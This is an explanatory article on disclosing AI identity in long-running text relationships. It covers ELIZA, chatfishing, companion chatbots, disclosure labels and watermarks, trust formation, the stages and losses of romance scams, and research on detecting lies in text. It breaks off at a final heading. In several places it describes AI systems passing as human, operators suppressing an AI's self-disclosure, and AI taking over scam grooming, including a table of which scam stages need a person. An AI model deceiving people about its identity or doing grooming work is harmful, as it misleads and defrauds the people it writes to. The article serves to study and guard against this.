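# Disclosure of AI identity in long-running text relationships with people

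## What is a text relationship, and what would it mean to disclose an AI in one?

A text relationship is one that two parties keep up for weeks or longer, mainly through written messages, and in which each knows the other almost entirely from what the other writes. Examples include pen friends, couples who met on a dating site and have yet to meet in person, and colleagues on different continents who have only ever emailed. A single chat with a shop's help desk is too short to count, and a married couple who text from work don't count because they also know each other in person.

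An AI can now write one side of such a correspondence, openly or in secret. AI identity disclosure, or disclosure for short, means telling a person that the party writing to them is an AI. It differs from "self-disclosure", which psychologists use to mean telling another party personal things about oneself. The idea is fairly simple for a one-off chat. It gets harder over months, because the person may learn the truth late, or may be writing to a human who has an AI do much of the writing.

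Many people write to an AI, but far fewer do it for company. OpenAI said at a press briefing that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 3 December 2026). In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or around ten million people, for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

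Other surveys give higher numbers. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that about a third of respondents had used AI chatbots for emotional support in the past year. The gap between a tenth and a third is probably due more to the samples and the wording of the questions than to any difference between the two countries. These surveys also can't count people who write to an AI without knowing it.

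### From ELIZA to California's bot law

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program searched the user's message for a keyword, matched the sentence against a pattern attached to that keyword, and rearranged the pieces into a reply. A user who typed that the program was very helpful might get back a question about what made them think so. If the program found no keyword, it replied with a stock remark or returned to an earlier message.

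The best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) explained that this worked because patients assume a psychiatrist's questions have a purpose, and so attribute to the psychiatrist an understanding that they supplied themselves. For example, a psychiatrist who hears about a boat ride and asks to hear about boats does not seem ignorant of boats.

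Users reacted to ELIZA in two ways that people often confuse. In the 1966 paper that introduced the program, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, by contrast, had watched him work on the program for a long time and, he wrote, knew that it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy even after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, *Weizenbaum’s secretary*, 2024).

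People have relied heavily on the secretary story, which is a single anecdote. Berry and Ciston, who work on ELIZA's archives, once wondered whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites, though they later wrote that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name. She may also have asked for privacy simply because, like most people, she didn't want her boss reading what she typed. Weizenbaum told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of the involvement he saw may have been acting. Despite these doubts, his distinction still holds between users who were wrong about what ELIZA was and users like the secretary, who was right about it and wanted privacy anyway.

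Forty years later the psychologist Robert Epstein had the opposite experience. In the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people. Epstein (2007), in *From Russia, with Love*, describes how he wrote to "Ivana", a woman from a dating site, for nearly four months before concluding that she was a program. She claimed to live in California, soon admitted to living in Russia, and wrote warm letters in broken English. After two months he was uneasy. They had never spoken by phone, her talk of meeting stayed vague, and her letters kept returning to her mother and friends but ignored what he had written about Vladimir Putin. When she mentioned a walk in the park in January, he looked up the weather in her city, found 12 degrees Fahrenheit and heavy snow, and asked her about it. She ignored the question. Finally he sent a line of random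 keystrokes, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother.

Epstein says he was fooled because he wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him, and because the bad English had lowered his expectations of how well she would follow a conversation. His test showed that nobody was reading his letters with any care, but it couldn't rule out a human swindler who sent the same prepared letters to hundreds of men. Epstein never found out who was behind Ivana, though he was mistaken about his correspondent in either case.

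Legislation came more than a decade later. California's first bot-disclosure law, the BOT Act, took effect in 2019. It covers bots that hide what they are to sell something or sway a vote, so it arguably would not have covered Ivana. The European Union's AI Act has since added a broader duty. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law offers much guidance on what reliable disclosure looks like in the middle of a live conversation.

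### Four situations, and who is mistaken in each

If Ivana was a program, she was a hidden AI, meaning an AI whose correspondent believes it is a human being. Whoever runs the AI knows this belief is false, and the correspondent usually holds other false beliefs too. In a romance scam, where someone uses a false persona to build an intimate relationship and obtain money, the victim is also wrong about the name, the photograph, the affection and the purpose. Telling the victim that an AI wrote the letters corrects only the belief that the writer was human, and leaves the victim to work out the rest.

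Things are less clear when a real person lets an AI write their messages. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* calls this practice on dating apps "chatfishing". Users paste a match's messages into ChatGPT, or upload screenshots to apps such as Rizz that suggest replies. In a survey by the dating company Match and researchers at the Kinsey Institute, 26% of US singles said they used AI to enhance their dating. The match believes that there is a real person who looks like the photos and is interested in meeting, and all of this may be true. But the match may be mistaken about who wrote the words, and so about whose wit and attentiveness they are warming to. A notice that "you are writing to an AI" would itself be misleading. An accurate notice would have to specify how much of the writing the AI does, which can range from fixing the spelling to running the whole exchange. Some matches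 may not be mistaken even about who wrote the words, since in a survey that Scientific American attributes to Norton, six in ten dating-app users thought they had already come across a conversation written by AI.

A companion chatbot is a product that a company openly sells as an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Its users normally know they are talking to an AI, because they chose the product and may have picked its name. JCOTS defines these products separately from general-purpose chatbots but concludes that the difference matters little for policy, because people use both for company, often without setting out to. Scientific American cites an MIT Media Lab analysis of an online community for people with AI partners, which found that many had first turned to a chatbot for help with writing or some practical problem.

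These users may still hold other beliefs that are open to question, above all that the companion feels something for them. Attributing feelings or intentions to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism, and people can do it while knowing what the thing is. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, cite the law professor Jeannie Marie Paterson, who holds that some users may never quite give up the idea that the companion is real, even after being told it is not.

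The newest of the four situations involves a user, an AI agent and the person the agent writes to. An AI agent is an AI system that acts by itself over time, for example by writing to other people on its user's behalf. The user knows about the agent, but the landlord, cousin or business contact who gets the messages may not, and may think the user wrote them. This resembles chatfishing, except that the user may never read a message before it goes out, and so can also be mistaken about what they have promised or confided under their own name. Using an agent this way need not involve deception. The dating app Volar, which closed in 2024, let people train an AI version of themselves to flirt with another member's AI before the owners met, and both sides had signed up for that. But Gausen and colleagues observe that AI is moving out of dedicated websites and into phone calls and messaging services,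 where people have long had reason to expect a human.

### Ways to disclose

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish three channels for disclosure. The most familiar is a label, an on-screen notice that the other party is an AI. A label is easy to add, but it depends on the operator, the company or person who puts the AI into service, and an operator who wants to deceive will leave it off. People also stop noticing labels. Labels have another serious limitation when an AI agent writes to someone for a user, because the recipient is looking at an ordinary inbox and can't see the label on the user's screen.

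A second channel is technical marking. A developer can build a watermark into text, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that only software can detect, or attach signed data about where the content came from. Marking could in principle reveal the AI in chatfishing, which the other channels mostly miss. But someone has to check for the mark, and if that is the reader, they must know that the tool exists, have access to it and understand the result. Attached data also tends to be lost when someone copies a sentence from one app into another.

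The third channel is the model's own words. If the AI writes that it is an AI, the disclosure is part of the message and doesn't depend on a particular interface. Gausen and colleagues favour this channel for that reason, although their tests show that an operator's instructions can suppress such disclosures almost completely. The channel also doesn't help when a person relays the AI's messages, because that person can leave the disclosure out.

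Timing is a separate choice. Disclosure can come at the start, before any attachment has formed, or as a reminder at intervals during use. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, rather than setting a fixed schedule, to reduce interruptions. Disclosure can also come afterwards, as when a researcher debriefs participants in an experiment or a platform writes to everyone a fake account had contacted.

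Another form is disclosure on request, in which the AI says truthfully that it is an AI when someone asks. Gausen and colleagues propose this version. They distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", which the AI must answer truthfully, from questions about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", to which it may say yes without denying that it is an AI. People who enjoy role-play can carry on undisturbed, while anyone in doubt can find out. However, the rule helps only those who ask. Epstein, who knew more about chatbots than almost anyone on that dating site, took two months to become uneasy, and in his account he never asks Ivana directly.

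### What a disclosure is for

People who argue about whether disclosure works often have different aims in mind. One aim is to correct a false belief, and researchers can test this simply by asking people afterwards what they think they are writing to. Another is to make people more careful, and researchers can test this by observing, for example, whether people send money, hand over secrets or act on bad advice. A third is to protect people's wellbeing. This takes longer to test because it concerns loneliness, distress and emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a correspondent for comfort to a degree that causes distress or impairs the rest of life.

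Knowing that a correspondent is an AI does not necessarily make people more careful about what they share. Frei and Sparzynski note research in which knowing that a system was artificial increased trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious users. This seems reasonable at first, since a machine will not gossip at work or think less of the writer, so there is less to be embarrassed about. But it may also store every word on a company's servers, and knowing that the correspondent is an AI does not by itself remind the writer of this.

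People can also become more cautious without knowing which of their contacts are AIs. A dating site that warns its members about bots in general may make them warier of everyone who writes to them, including real people. Gausen and colleagues worry about this effect on a larger scale. If any message could come from an AI that is hard to detect, people may become permanently suspicious, which is tiring and makes every message less believable.

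Of the aims of disclosure, protecting wellbeing has the least to do with identity. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot already knows it is an AI, so a label can fully meet the first aim without changing how much they come to depend on the chatbot. Frei and Sparzynski point to users who felt they had lost a friend when a software update changed their companion's personality. The aims can also conflict. Telling someone after four months that their correspondent is a program corrects a false belief, but it can hurt them. Epstein's subtitle describes him as "somewhat humiliated", though he had lost only time.

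One response is to tell people more. Frei and Sparzynski speak well of a North Carolina bill under which an AI companion would have to state that it is a statistical model made to mimic conversation, is not sentient, and has no emotions such as love. This suits companion users better than a bare identity label because it addresses beliefs they may actually hold, which the label does not. It may not be enough, though. If IEEE Spectrum's account is right, Weizenbaum gave ELIZA's users much the same explanation in the 1960s, and they remained attached to the program.

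## How do people come to trust someone they have only read?

Epstein grew attached to Ivana through letters alone, though many researchers who studied computer messaging in the 1970s and 1980s had thought text was too limited for close relationships because it leaves out tone of voice, facial expression and touch. Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, disagreed. In *Interpersonal Effects in Computer-Mediated Interaction* (1992), he proposed social information processing theory, according to which time makes up for the missing cues.

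### How closeness builds up in writing

Walther assumed that people want to know what the other person is like, whatever the medium, and will use any evidence they can get. In text that means word choice, spelling, jokes, how long a reply took, and whether the writer remembered last week's job interview. Each message reveals less than a few minutes of talk would, and typing is slower than speaking, so an impression takes longer to form. If, for example, an evening of messages reveals a quarter as much as an evening in a café, two correspondents should know each other about as well after four evenings of messages as after one in the café. This works only if the exchange goes on long enough and both people care enough to keep reading for clues, so an experiment that lasts half an hour will make text look colder than it is.

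Four years later Walther went further with the hyperpersonal model, which explains how two people can become closer through text than they would have in person. The writer chooses what to mention and can redraft it, so the reader sees an edited version of them. The reader tends to fill the gaps generously, perhaps taking a shared taste in music as a sign of a shared outlook on life. Neither has to control their face or answer on the spot, so both can put that effort into the words. The reader then replies to the person they have imagined, and the writer, flattered, starts to live up to that image. For example, someone praised as a good listener will probably ask more questions in the next letter.

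These two theories make different predictions about accuracy. If people only gathered clues slowly, their impressions should get more accurate as the clues came in. Under the hyperpersonal model, an impression can get warmer without getting more accurate, as long as nothing contradicts it. Meeting in person often contradicts it. Most online daters try to meet within weeks to see whether the person matches the profile, according to *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013).

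Self-disclosure helps people build trust faster. In *Social Penetration* (1973), Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor described how new acquaintances move from safe topics to private ones, with each confidence inviting a similar one in return. Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller pooled the research in *Self-Disclosure and Liking* (1994) and found that people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and come to like others by confiding in them. Because of this last effect, a fraud victim's own confidences can deepen the attachment even if everything the correspondent told them was invented. Psychologists can make strangers feel close in under an hour with the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which both people answer increasingly personal questions, and researchers have since tried it with an AI as the partner.

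### Why people believe what they read

People can feel close to someone and still doubt what they say, so closeness alone doesn't explain belief. Timothy Levine, another communication researcher, argued in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people believe what others tell them unless something prompts them not to. Usually they don't even consider whether a message is honest. Levine thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time, and someone who checked every statement would struggle to get things done or keep friends. The drawback is that people also tend to believe liars.

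Levine lists several things that can trigger suspicion: an obvious motive for lying, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a clash with known facts, or a warning from a third party. If the trigger is weak, the person goes back to believing, but if it is strong, they start looking for evidence. The decisive evidence usually comes from outside the conversation, such as a document, a witness or a confession. Text shows little of a correspondent's manner, so readers mostly have to rely on the other triggers, as Epstein did with Ivana's letters and the weather report.

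The truth default also covers things that nobody says. People don't open a letter by stating that they are human, because the reader assumes it. An AI that hasn't disclosed what it is can therefore benefit from that assumption for months without making a false statement about its identity, if nobody asks.

### How a romance scam unfolds

Romance scams are the most thoroughly studied case of people trusting someone they have only read, or mostly read. Whitty, a psychologist, interviewed 20 victims, typically for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and four had believed a scammer without paying. The false relationships lasted from a couple of months to three years.

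Whitty built a seven-stage model from these interviews. In the first stage, before any contact, the victim hopes to find an ideal partner. In the second, they come across a profile that seems to fit, with an attractive stolen photograph and perhaps a respectable career or a recent bereavement. The third stage is grooming, in which the scammer spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust. In the fourth, which Whitty calls the sting, the scammer asks for money, which may be a small gift to test the victim's reaction or a large sum to deal with a sudden crisis. The requests continue in the fifth stage. Victims who pay hear of new crises, and those who refuse may get a smaller request or more grooming. In a few cases there was a sixth stage after the money ran out, in which scammers pressed victims into sexual acts on camera and sometimes used the recordings for blackmail. The seventh stage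 is re-victimisation, by the same criminals or new ones.

Whitty uses the hyperpersonal model to explain why grooming works. The scammer claims to live or work abroad, which gives both sides a reason not to meet, so they keep writing long after ordinary daters would have checked the profile against the person. During that time the scammer learns what the victim wants in a partner and supplies it. Victims told the scammers secrets they had never told anyone, including former partners. They also reread old emails, which they couldn't have done with a phone call.

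The routine mattered as well. One woman, whom Whitty calls Judy, got an email from the criminal every morning and chatted with him online for about two hours every night. Nearly all of their contact was typed, but she remarked that people can live together and talk less than they did. She worried about him when a message was late and was relieved when it came.

Grooming doesn't always take long, though. Another victim, Fiona, had been in contact with her scammer for about a month when he invented a crisis, and she sent more than £90,000 over one weekend. He had already asked her what she wanted to do with her life and how much money she had.

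Whitty found that many of the fraud victims she studied did examine the details, although some researchers had suggested that strong emotion stops victims from doing so. They asked for proof and received boarding passes and official-looking letters. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, which reminded her of the well-known Nigerian email fraud. When she asked about it, the scammer added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Most of the victims also had a friend or relative who told them it was a scam.

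On Levine's account, these people had plenty of triggers, including odd facts and third-party warnings. Whitty attributes their persistence partly to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away. She also argues that victims persisted because they had already put a great deal into the relationship and kept coming close to what they wanted, as when a partner supposedly had an accident on the way to the airport. The truth default therefore seems to explain the first weeks of a scam better than the later months, when new evidence also has to overcome the victim's own reasons to go on believing.

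One of the men who never lost money shows how much trust depends on the scammer's patience. He broke off contact with one scammer after two weeks, when a supposed business trip to Nigeria led to a request for money. During the interview, it became clear that a second scammer, who claimed to live in Romania, was also deceiving him. The second scammer had waited more than a year before asking for money, and the man thought the relationship was genuine.

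### What the crime script adds

Twenty interviews are a small basis for a general model, and other researchers have proposed different ones. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) reviewed 50 studies, ten of which contained their own models. They combined the findings into a "crime script", a criminologist's step-by-step account of how offenders commit a particular kind of crime. It has nine scenes: preparation, choosing a target, first contact, moving to a private channel, grooming, the sting, payment, further pressure when the victim can't or won't pay more, and the aftermath.

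Victims can't see much of what the script adds to Whitty's model. Many scammers work in groups that train newcomers and give them written guidance on what to say. They research their targets and adapt the persona to suit them. They nearly always try to move the conversation off the dating site or social network early, which cuts the victim off from the platform's monitoring and reporting tools. Other signs that a victim or police officer might recognise are requests to keep the relationship secret, meetings that always fall through, growing emergencies, and promises that the money will be repaid.

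Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan also found that scams rarely move through their stages in a fixed order. If a victim hesitates over a payment, the scammer often goes back to grooming, or tries guilt, silence or a threat to end the relationship. Most scams last several months, but some end within days, and the longest on record lasted eight years. It is therefore hard to tell which stage someone has reached, since a loving message may come before the first request for money or after the tenth.

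In romance-baiting, also known as "pig-butchering", organised groups lead the victim into a fake investment. The victim sees false profits on a website or app the criminals control, invests more, and is told to pay taxes and fees before withdrawing the money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), cryptocurrency frauds of this type come largely from criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The person sending the affectionate messages may therefore be a captive following instructions.

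The script has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Nobody has yet tested it against court files or new cases. Most of the evidence comes from victims and investigators, with very little from offenders, and most of the studies are from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. The evidence is probably also biased towards scams that worked, because people who lost interest after the third message have little reason to report it or volunteer for a long interview. The research therefore can't show how often these tactics fail.

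### How much money people lose

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 23,159 complaints of "confidence/romance" fraud in 2025, with reported losses of $929 million. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) gave a higher total, announcing that reported losses to romance scams rose 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million". This must be a misprint for billion, because FTC data quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* show 55,604 reports and more than $1.16 billion in losses in the first nine months.

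The FTC also reported a loss of $2,020 per person, presumably a median, since the nine-month total averages about $21,000 per report. That would mean a typical victim loses about $2,000, and a minority who lose far more account for most of the money. Adding the two agencies' totals could count some cases twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

The FBI's category also fits poorly. It includes calls from people pretending to be a relative in distress, which involve no long correspondence, and leaves out romance-baiting cases that the FBI files under investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the criminals typically make contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps. The FBI doesn't say how much of the $7.2 billion began with a courtship. If an eighth of it did, the total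 for romance scams would be nearly double the official one.

Many victims of romance scams never report them. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, a review of the research, attributes the persistently low reporting to embarrassment. Buchanan and Whitty (2013), in *The online dating romance scam*, note that Britain's national fraud reporting centre identified 592 victims in the year to April 2011, while a nationally representative survey implied almost 230,000 victims in about four years. If both figures are right, only about one case in a hundred reached the centre. But such a survey estimate depends on the small fraction of respondents who answer yes, so a few mistaken answers can change it considerably.

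More recent estimates cover all kinds of fraud. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, puts the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans in 2025 at $148 billion, over seven times what people reported to the FBI. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC estimated that fraud may have cost consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024. Multiplying the romance figure by seven would be a guess, because victims may be more ashamed of romance scams than of other fraud, such as false invoices, and so report them less often.

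Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. In Australia, reported losses to romance scams fell from A$34.3 million in 2023 to A$23.6 million in 2024, and the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by September, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026). Some of that fall and rise could come from changes in how many victims came forward.

### Who the victims are

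There is little evidence that romance scam victims are especially lonely, although people often picture them as lonely, elderly and too trusting. Buchanan and Whitty sent a survey to more than 250,000 members of an online matchmaking company and got 853 usable responses. Of these respondents, 137 had believed a scammer at some point, though most of them had lost no money. The researchers expected victims to be lonelier, more outgoing, more agreeable, more sensation-seeking, more romantic and less anxious than other members, but only the prediction about romantic beliefs held up.

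Idealisation, the expectation that a true love will be close to perfect, was the belief that mattered most. Buchanan and Whitty repeated the survey with 397 people from a support website for victims and got the same result. This fits the hyperpersonal model, in which readers imagine much of what attracts them to a correspondent. The psychiatrist Chuang (2021), in *Romance Scams*, suggests that victims may also have unusually vivid mental images of the person they love, but has not tested the idea. The effect of romantic beliefs was small. The statistical models accounted for roughly 3% of the variation between victims and non-victims in the first survey and 7% in the second. A dating site that warned only its most romantic members would miss many future victims and bother many people who were never at risk.

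These results don't rule out loneliness as a factor. Buchanan and Whitty compared victims with other dating-site users, and that whole group may be lonelier than average. Loneliness might make people more likely to join a dating site but no more likely than other members to believe a scammer once they are there. The surveys also left out people whom scammers first approached elsewhere. Of the people who reported romance scam losses in 2025, almost six in ten traced the scam back to social media, according to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*.

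*Scammed by Love* (Cole, 2024), a smaller US survey, covered 31 victims, 27 of them women, who had lost an average of $133,647. Older victims tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.58 between age and losses, while loneliness and trust had no significant link to the amount. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect of loneliness. Because everyone surveyed had lost money, the results can't show who becomes a victim.

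Isolation may matter more in particular groups. Chew, Ponsford and Gould (2024), in *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, interviewed 20 Australian clinicians and service providers whose clients had brain injuries. Half of the 34 scams they described were romance or friendship scams. The clinicians blamed isolation along with poor memory, impulsiveness and difficulty judging risk. This is professional opinion about selected clients, with no comparison group, but it is a reason not to dismiss loneliness altogether.

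The evidence for age is stronger, but limited. People aged 60 and over filed 10,188 of the FBI's romance complaints in 2025, or 47% of those that gave an age. They make up about three in ten US adults, so they are over-represented, but younger people still filed more than half of these complaints. The age difference is larger for money lost. The security company SOCRadar, summarising the FBI's figures, gives losses of $584 million for people aged 60 and over, or about $57,000 per complaint, compared with about $13,000 for people in their twenties. Older people tend to have more savings, so their larger losses don't show that they are easier to deceive.

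Victims are also often well educated. Twenty-two of Cole's 31 had a college degree. Whitty's *Do You Love Me?* (2018) compared romance scam victims with people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing fraud, and found that the victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women. Global Dating Insights, reporting on a survey of over 700 victims of online fraud, mentions one possible explanation, which is that educated people are overconfident about spotting a scam. A simpler one is that educated people are more likely to fill in questionnaires. In China, *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud* found that victims were younger and less educated than non-victims, though that study covered all kinds of online fraud.

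The findings on impulsivity conflict. Whitty's 2018 study found that victims scored higher on impulsivity and sensation seeking, but Buchanan and Whitty had found no effect of sensation seeking. The comparison groups may explain this, since people who date strangers from the internet might all score fairly high. In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, 261 people tried to tell scam profiles from genuine ones, and the more impulsive participants did better. So did those with weaker romantic beliefs, in line with the earlier surveys. But impulsivity could help people judge a stranger's profile and still make them less likely to doubt someone after three months of daily messages.

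Idealisation is the trait with the most consistent support, but even it predicts little. A campaign aimed at lonely pensioners would reach some of the people who could lose the most money, but it would miss most of those who complain to the FBI.

### Which steps need a person?

The partner in a romance scam, such as a general or a widowed engineer, doesn't exist, so that person's actual presence can't be what the victim comes to trust. But somebody does write the messages, and the scam may depend on what a human writer brings to them. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan didn't sort their nine scenes by this question, but their descriptions allow a rough answer.

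| Scene | Would attentive messages be enough? |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Partly. Software can produce a persona and a photograph, but people set up the operation. |
| Choosing a target and first contact | Yes. Some scammers already send the same opening message to large numbers of people. |
| Moving to a private channel | Yes. |
| Grooming | Mostly. Some scammers add phone calls, video or gifts. |
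| The sting | Mostly. Supposed doctors or lawyers sometimes contact the victim too. |
| Payment | No. Someone has to control the accounts and move the money. |
| The squeeze | Mostly. Threats can arrive as messages, though some scams have involved physical danger. |
| The aftermath | Yes, when it consists of renewed contact. |

The parts of a scam that most clearly need people involve money and physical force. Some of the women Whitty describes travelled to Ghana to sign documents, and armed men held them there for days. Trust forms earlier, during grooming, which consists largely of reading what the victim writes, remembering it, and replying warmly and on time. Neither Walther's theories nor the research on self-disclosure requires a human to do this. A reader can gather clues about any correspondent that writes in a consistent character, and can idealise it too. Confiding in the correspondent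 should affect the reader in the same way whether it is a person or an AI.

These cases call for caution, partly because many victims also heard a voice. One of Whitty's interviewees had talked so much with "Jim", a diplomat in her scammer's story, that she still missed his friendship. Phone calls may have kept some of these relationships going through doubts that would have ended them if the contact had been only in text. Human scammers also judge when a victim is ready for a request and repair the story when it breaks down, as with the Nigerian ambassador. Ivana's letters contained no such repairs, and Epstein eventually caught on.

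Official figures are a poor guide to how much of this work AI already does. The FBI linked 626 of its 2025 romance complaints to AI, with losses of $19 million, or about 2% of the total. Victims can report AI use only if they notice it, and a well-written message gives no sign of it. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found reports of scammers using chatbots and faked video but little systematic evidence. Researchers have studied the question more directly through a seven-day experiment and interviews with people who had worked in scam operations.

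Every victim in this research thought they were writing to a human, so the findings apply most directly to AI that passes as human. Users of companion chatbots usually know they are talking to an AI, but they may still have a routine like Judy's, with a message every morning and a long chat every night, and they may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. Romance scams can't show how strong a bond these habits create without the belief in a human partner, because the victims had both.

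## Can people tell from the messages that they are being deceived?

Telling lies from the truth is hard even for people who know to look for lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without a lie detector or special training. In most of these experiments, half the statements were lies, and a typical statement lasted about a minute. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 48% of the lies, because they tended to believe people, as truth-default theory predicts.

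Experience doesn't seem to help much. Police officers, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than ordinary people who judged the same statements. The best group in any experiment averaged 73% accuracy, and Bond and DePaulo think chance explains the occasional high score. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard the speaker, and better than people who watched a silent video. But a transcript records speech, while someone writing a letter has time to prepare. Prepared lies were harder to spot than spontaneous ones in experiments that compared the two.

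People do better than guessing, though. On average, the judges rated true statements as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations. This effect is larger than most in social psychology but too small to be of much practical use. The experiments may also overstate how well people detect lies in daily life, because they make everyone consider whether each statement is a lie, which people seldom do otherwise.

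### Do liars write differently?

People might fail to detect deception because they look for the wrong signs, or because the right signs are too faint. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations and attributed the failure mostly to faint signs. To look for such signs in word choice, Hauch and her colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, pooled 44 studies in which software had counted words in true and false accounts. The table gives some of the differences they found, measured in standard deviations (Hedges's g).

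| Feature of the account | In lies | Size of difference (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | Lower | 0.48 |
| Angry words | More | 0.27 |
| Total number of words | Fewer | 0.24 |
| Words that draw distinctions, such as "but" and "without" | Fewer | 0.24 |
| Denials, such as "no" and "never" | More | 0.15 |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer | 0.14 |

The usual explanation is that making things up takes effort, which leaves less attention for rich or complicated language. Liars may also feel bad and distance themselves from the story by saying "I" less often.

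These differences are real on average but almost useless for judging one person. Suppose true accounts average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 100. A g of 0.24 means false accounts average 176 words. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 40% of false accounts are still longer than the average true one. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the best simple rule would call every account under 188 words a lie and be right only 55% of the time. The same kind of rule based on the variety of content words, the strongest feature in the table, would be right just under 60% of the time.

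The signs of lying are even weaker in typed text. The difference in length was 0.33 for handwritten accounts but only 0.10 for typed ones. In one of the experiments Hauch included, software secretly recorded people's typing and showed that they edited their messages more when they were lying, but the recipient of a message can't see those edits.

The signs of lying can also reverse from one setting to another. For *What Lies Beneath*, Toma and Hancock (2012) measured online daters' height and weight in a New York laboratory and read their age from their driving licences. They compared the results with the daters' profiles to score how much each person had lied, then used software to analyse what 78 of them had written about themselves. The bigger liars wrote less, said "I" less often and used more denials, much as Hauch found. But they also used fewer negative words, such as "hate" and "hurt",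 whereas liars in Hauch's studies tended to use more. Toma and Hancock suggest that the daters were trying to sound attractive. A reader who treated negative words as a sign of lying would have suspected the more honest daters.

Together, these four features explained 23% of the variation in how much people had lied. That is a lot for this kind of research, but the formula came from the same 78 profiles it was tested on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

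When 62 students read the same profiles and rated how trustworthy the daters seemed, their ratings were unrelated to the daters' lies. They sorted daters into more and less honest with 48.7% accuracy, and judged only 14 of the 78 daters untrustworthy. The students put more trust in people who wrote longer profiles in shorter sentences, used more articles ("a" and "the") and said "you" less. Of these features, only profile length was related to honesty.

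The daters were also real people who had slightly understated their weight or age, a much smaller lie than inventing a general in Iraq. The same traces of deception are unlikely in a romance scam, where the writer may be pasting from someone else's script. They are even less likely in text from an AI, because the explanations for them depend on a person's effort and discomfort.

### How often is a suspicion right?

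Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the consequences of this design. In everyday life, most correspondents are genuine, so suspicion is much less reliable than one would expect from the 54% accuracy rate.

If 2% of correspondents are false, and a reader judges both false and genuine ones correctly 54% of the time, then out of 10,000 correspondents the reader will rightly suspect 108 of the 200 false ones (54%) and wrongly suspect 4,508 of the 9,800 genuine ones (46%). The 2% is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true figure and it will differ between a dating site and a work inbox.

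| | Reader suspects | Reader trusts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False correspondents | 108 | 92 | 200 |
| Genuine correspondents | 4,508 | 5,292 | 9,800 |
| Total | 4,616 | 5,384 | 10,000 |

Of the 4,616 people the reader suspects, 108 (about 2.3%) are false. That is barely above the 2% chance that any correspondent is false, so the reader's suspicion adds almost no information. Trust is no more informative, since 92 of the 5,384 trusted correspondents (1.7%) are false. Using Bond and DePaulo's separate accuracy rates for lies and truths, instead of 54% for both, raises the 2.3% only to about 2.4%.

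Even a reader who was right 90% of the time would suspect 180 false correspondents and 980 genuine ones, so only about 16% of the suspicions would be correct. Such a suspicion would justify asking for a video call, but not accusing anyone.

In the calculation, a suspicion means a vague feeling about how someone writes. A specific discovery, such as finding the same photograph under another name, is far stronger evidence of deception because it would rarely happen with a genuine correspondent.

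### Telling an AI from a person

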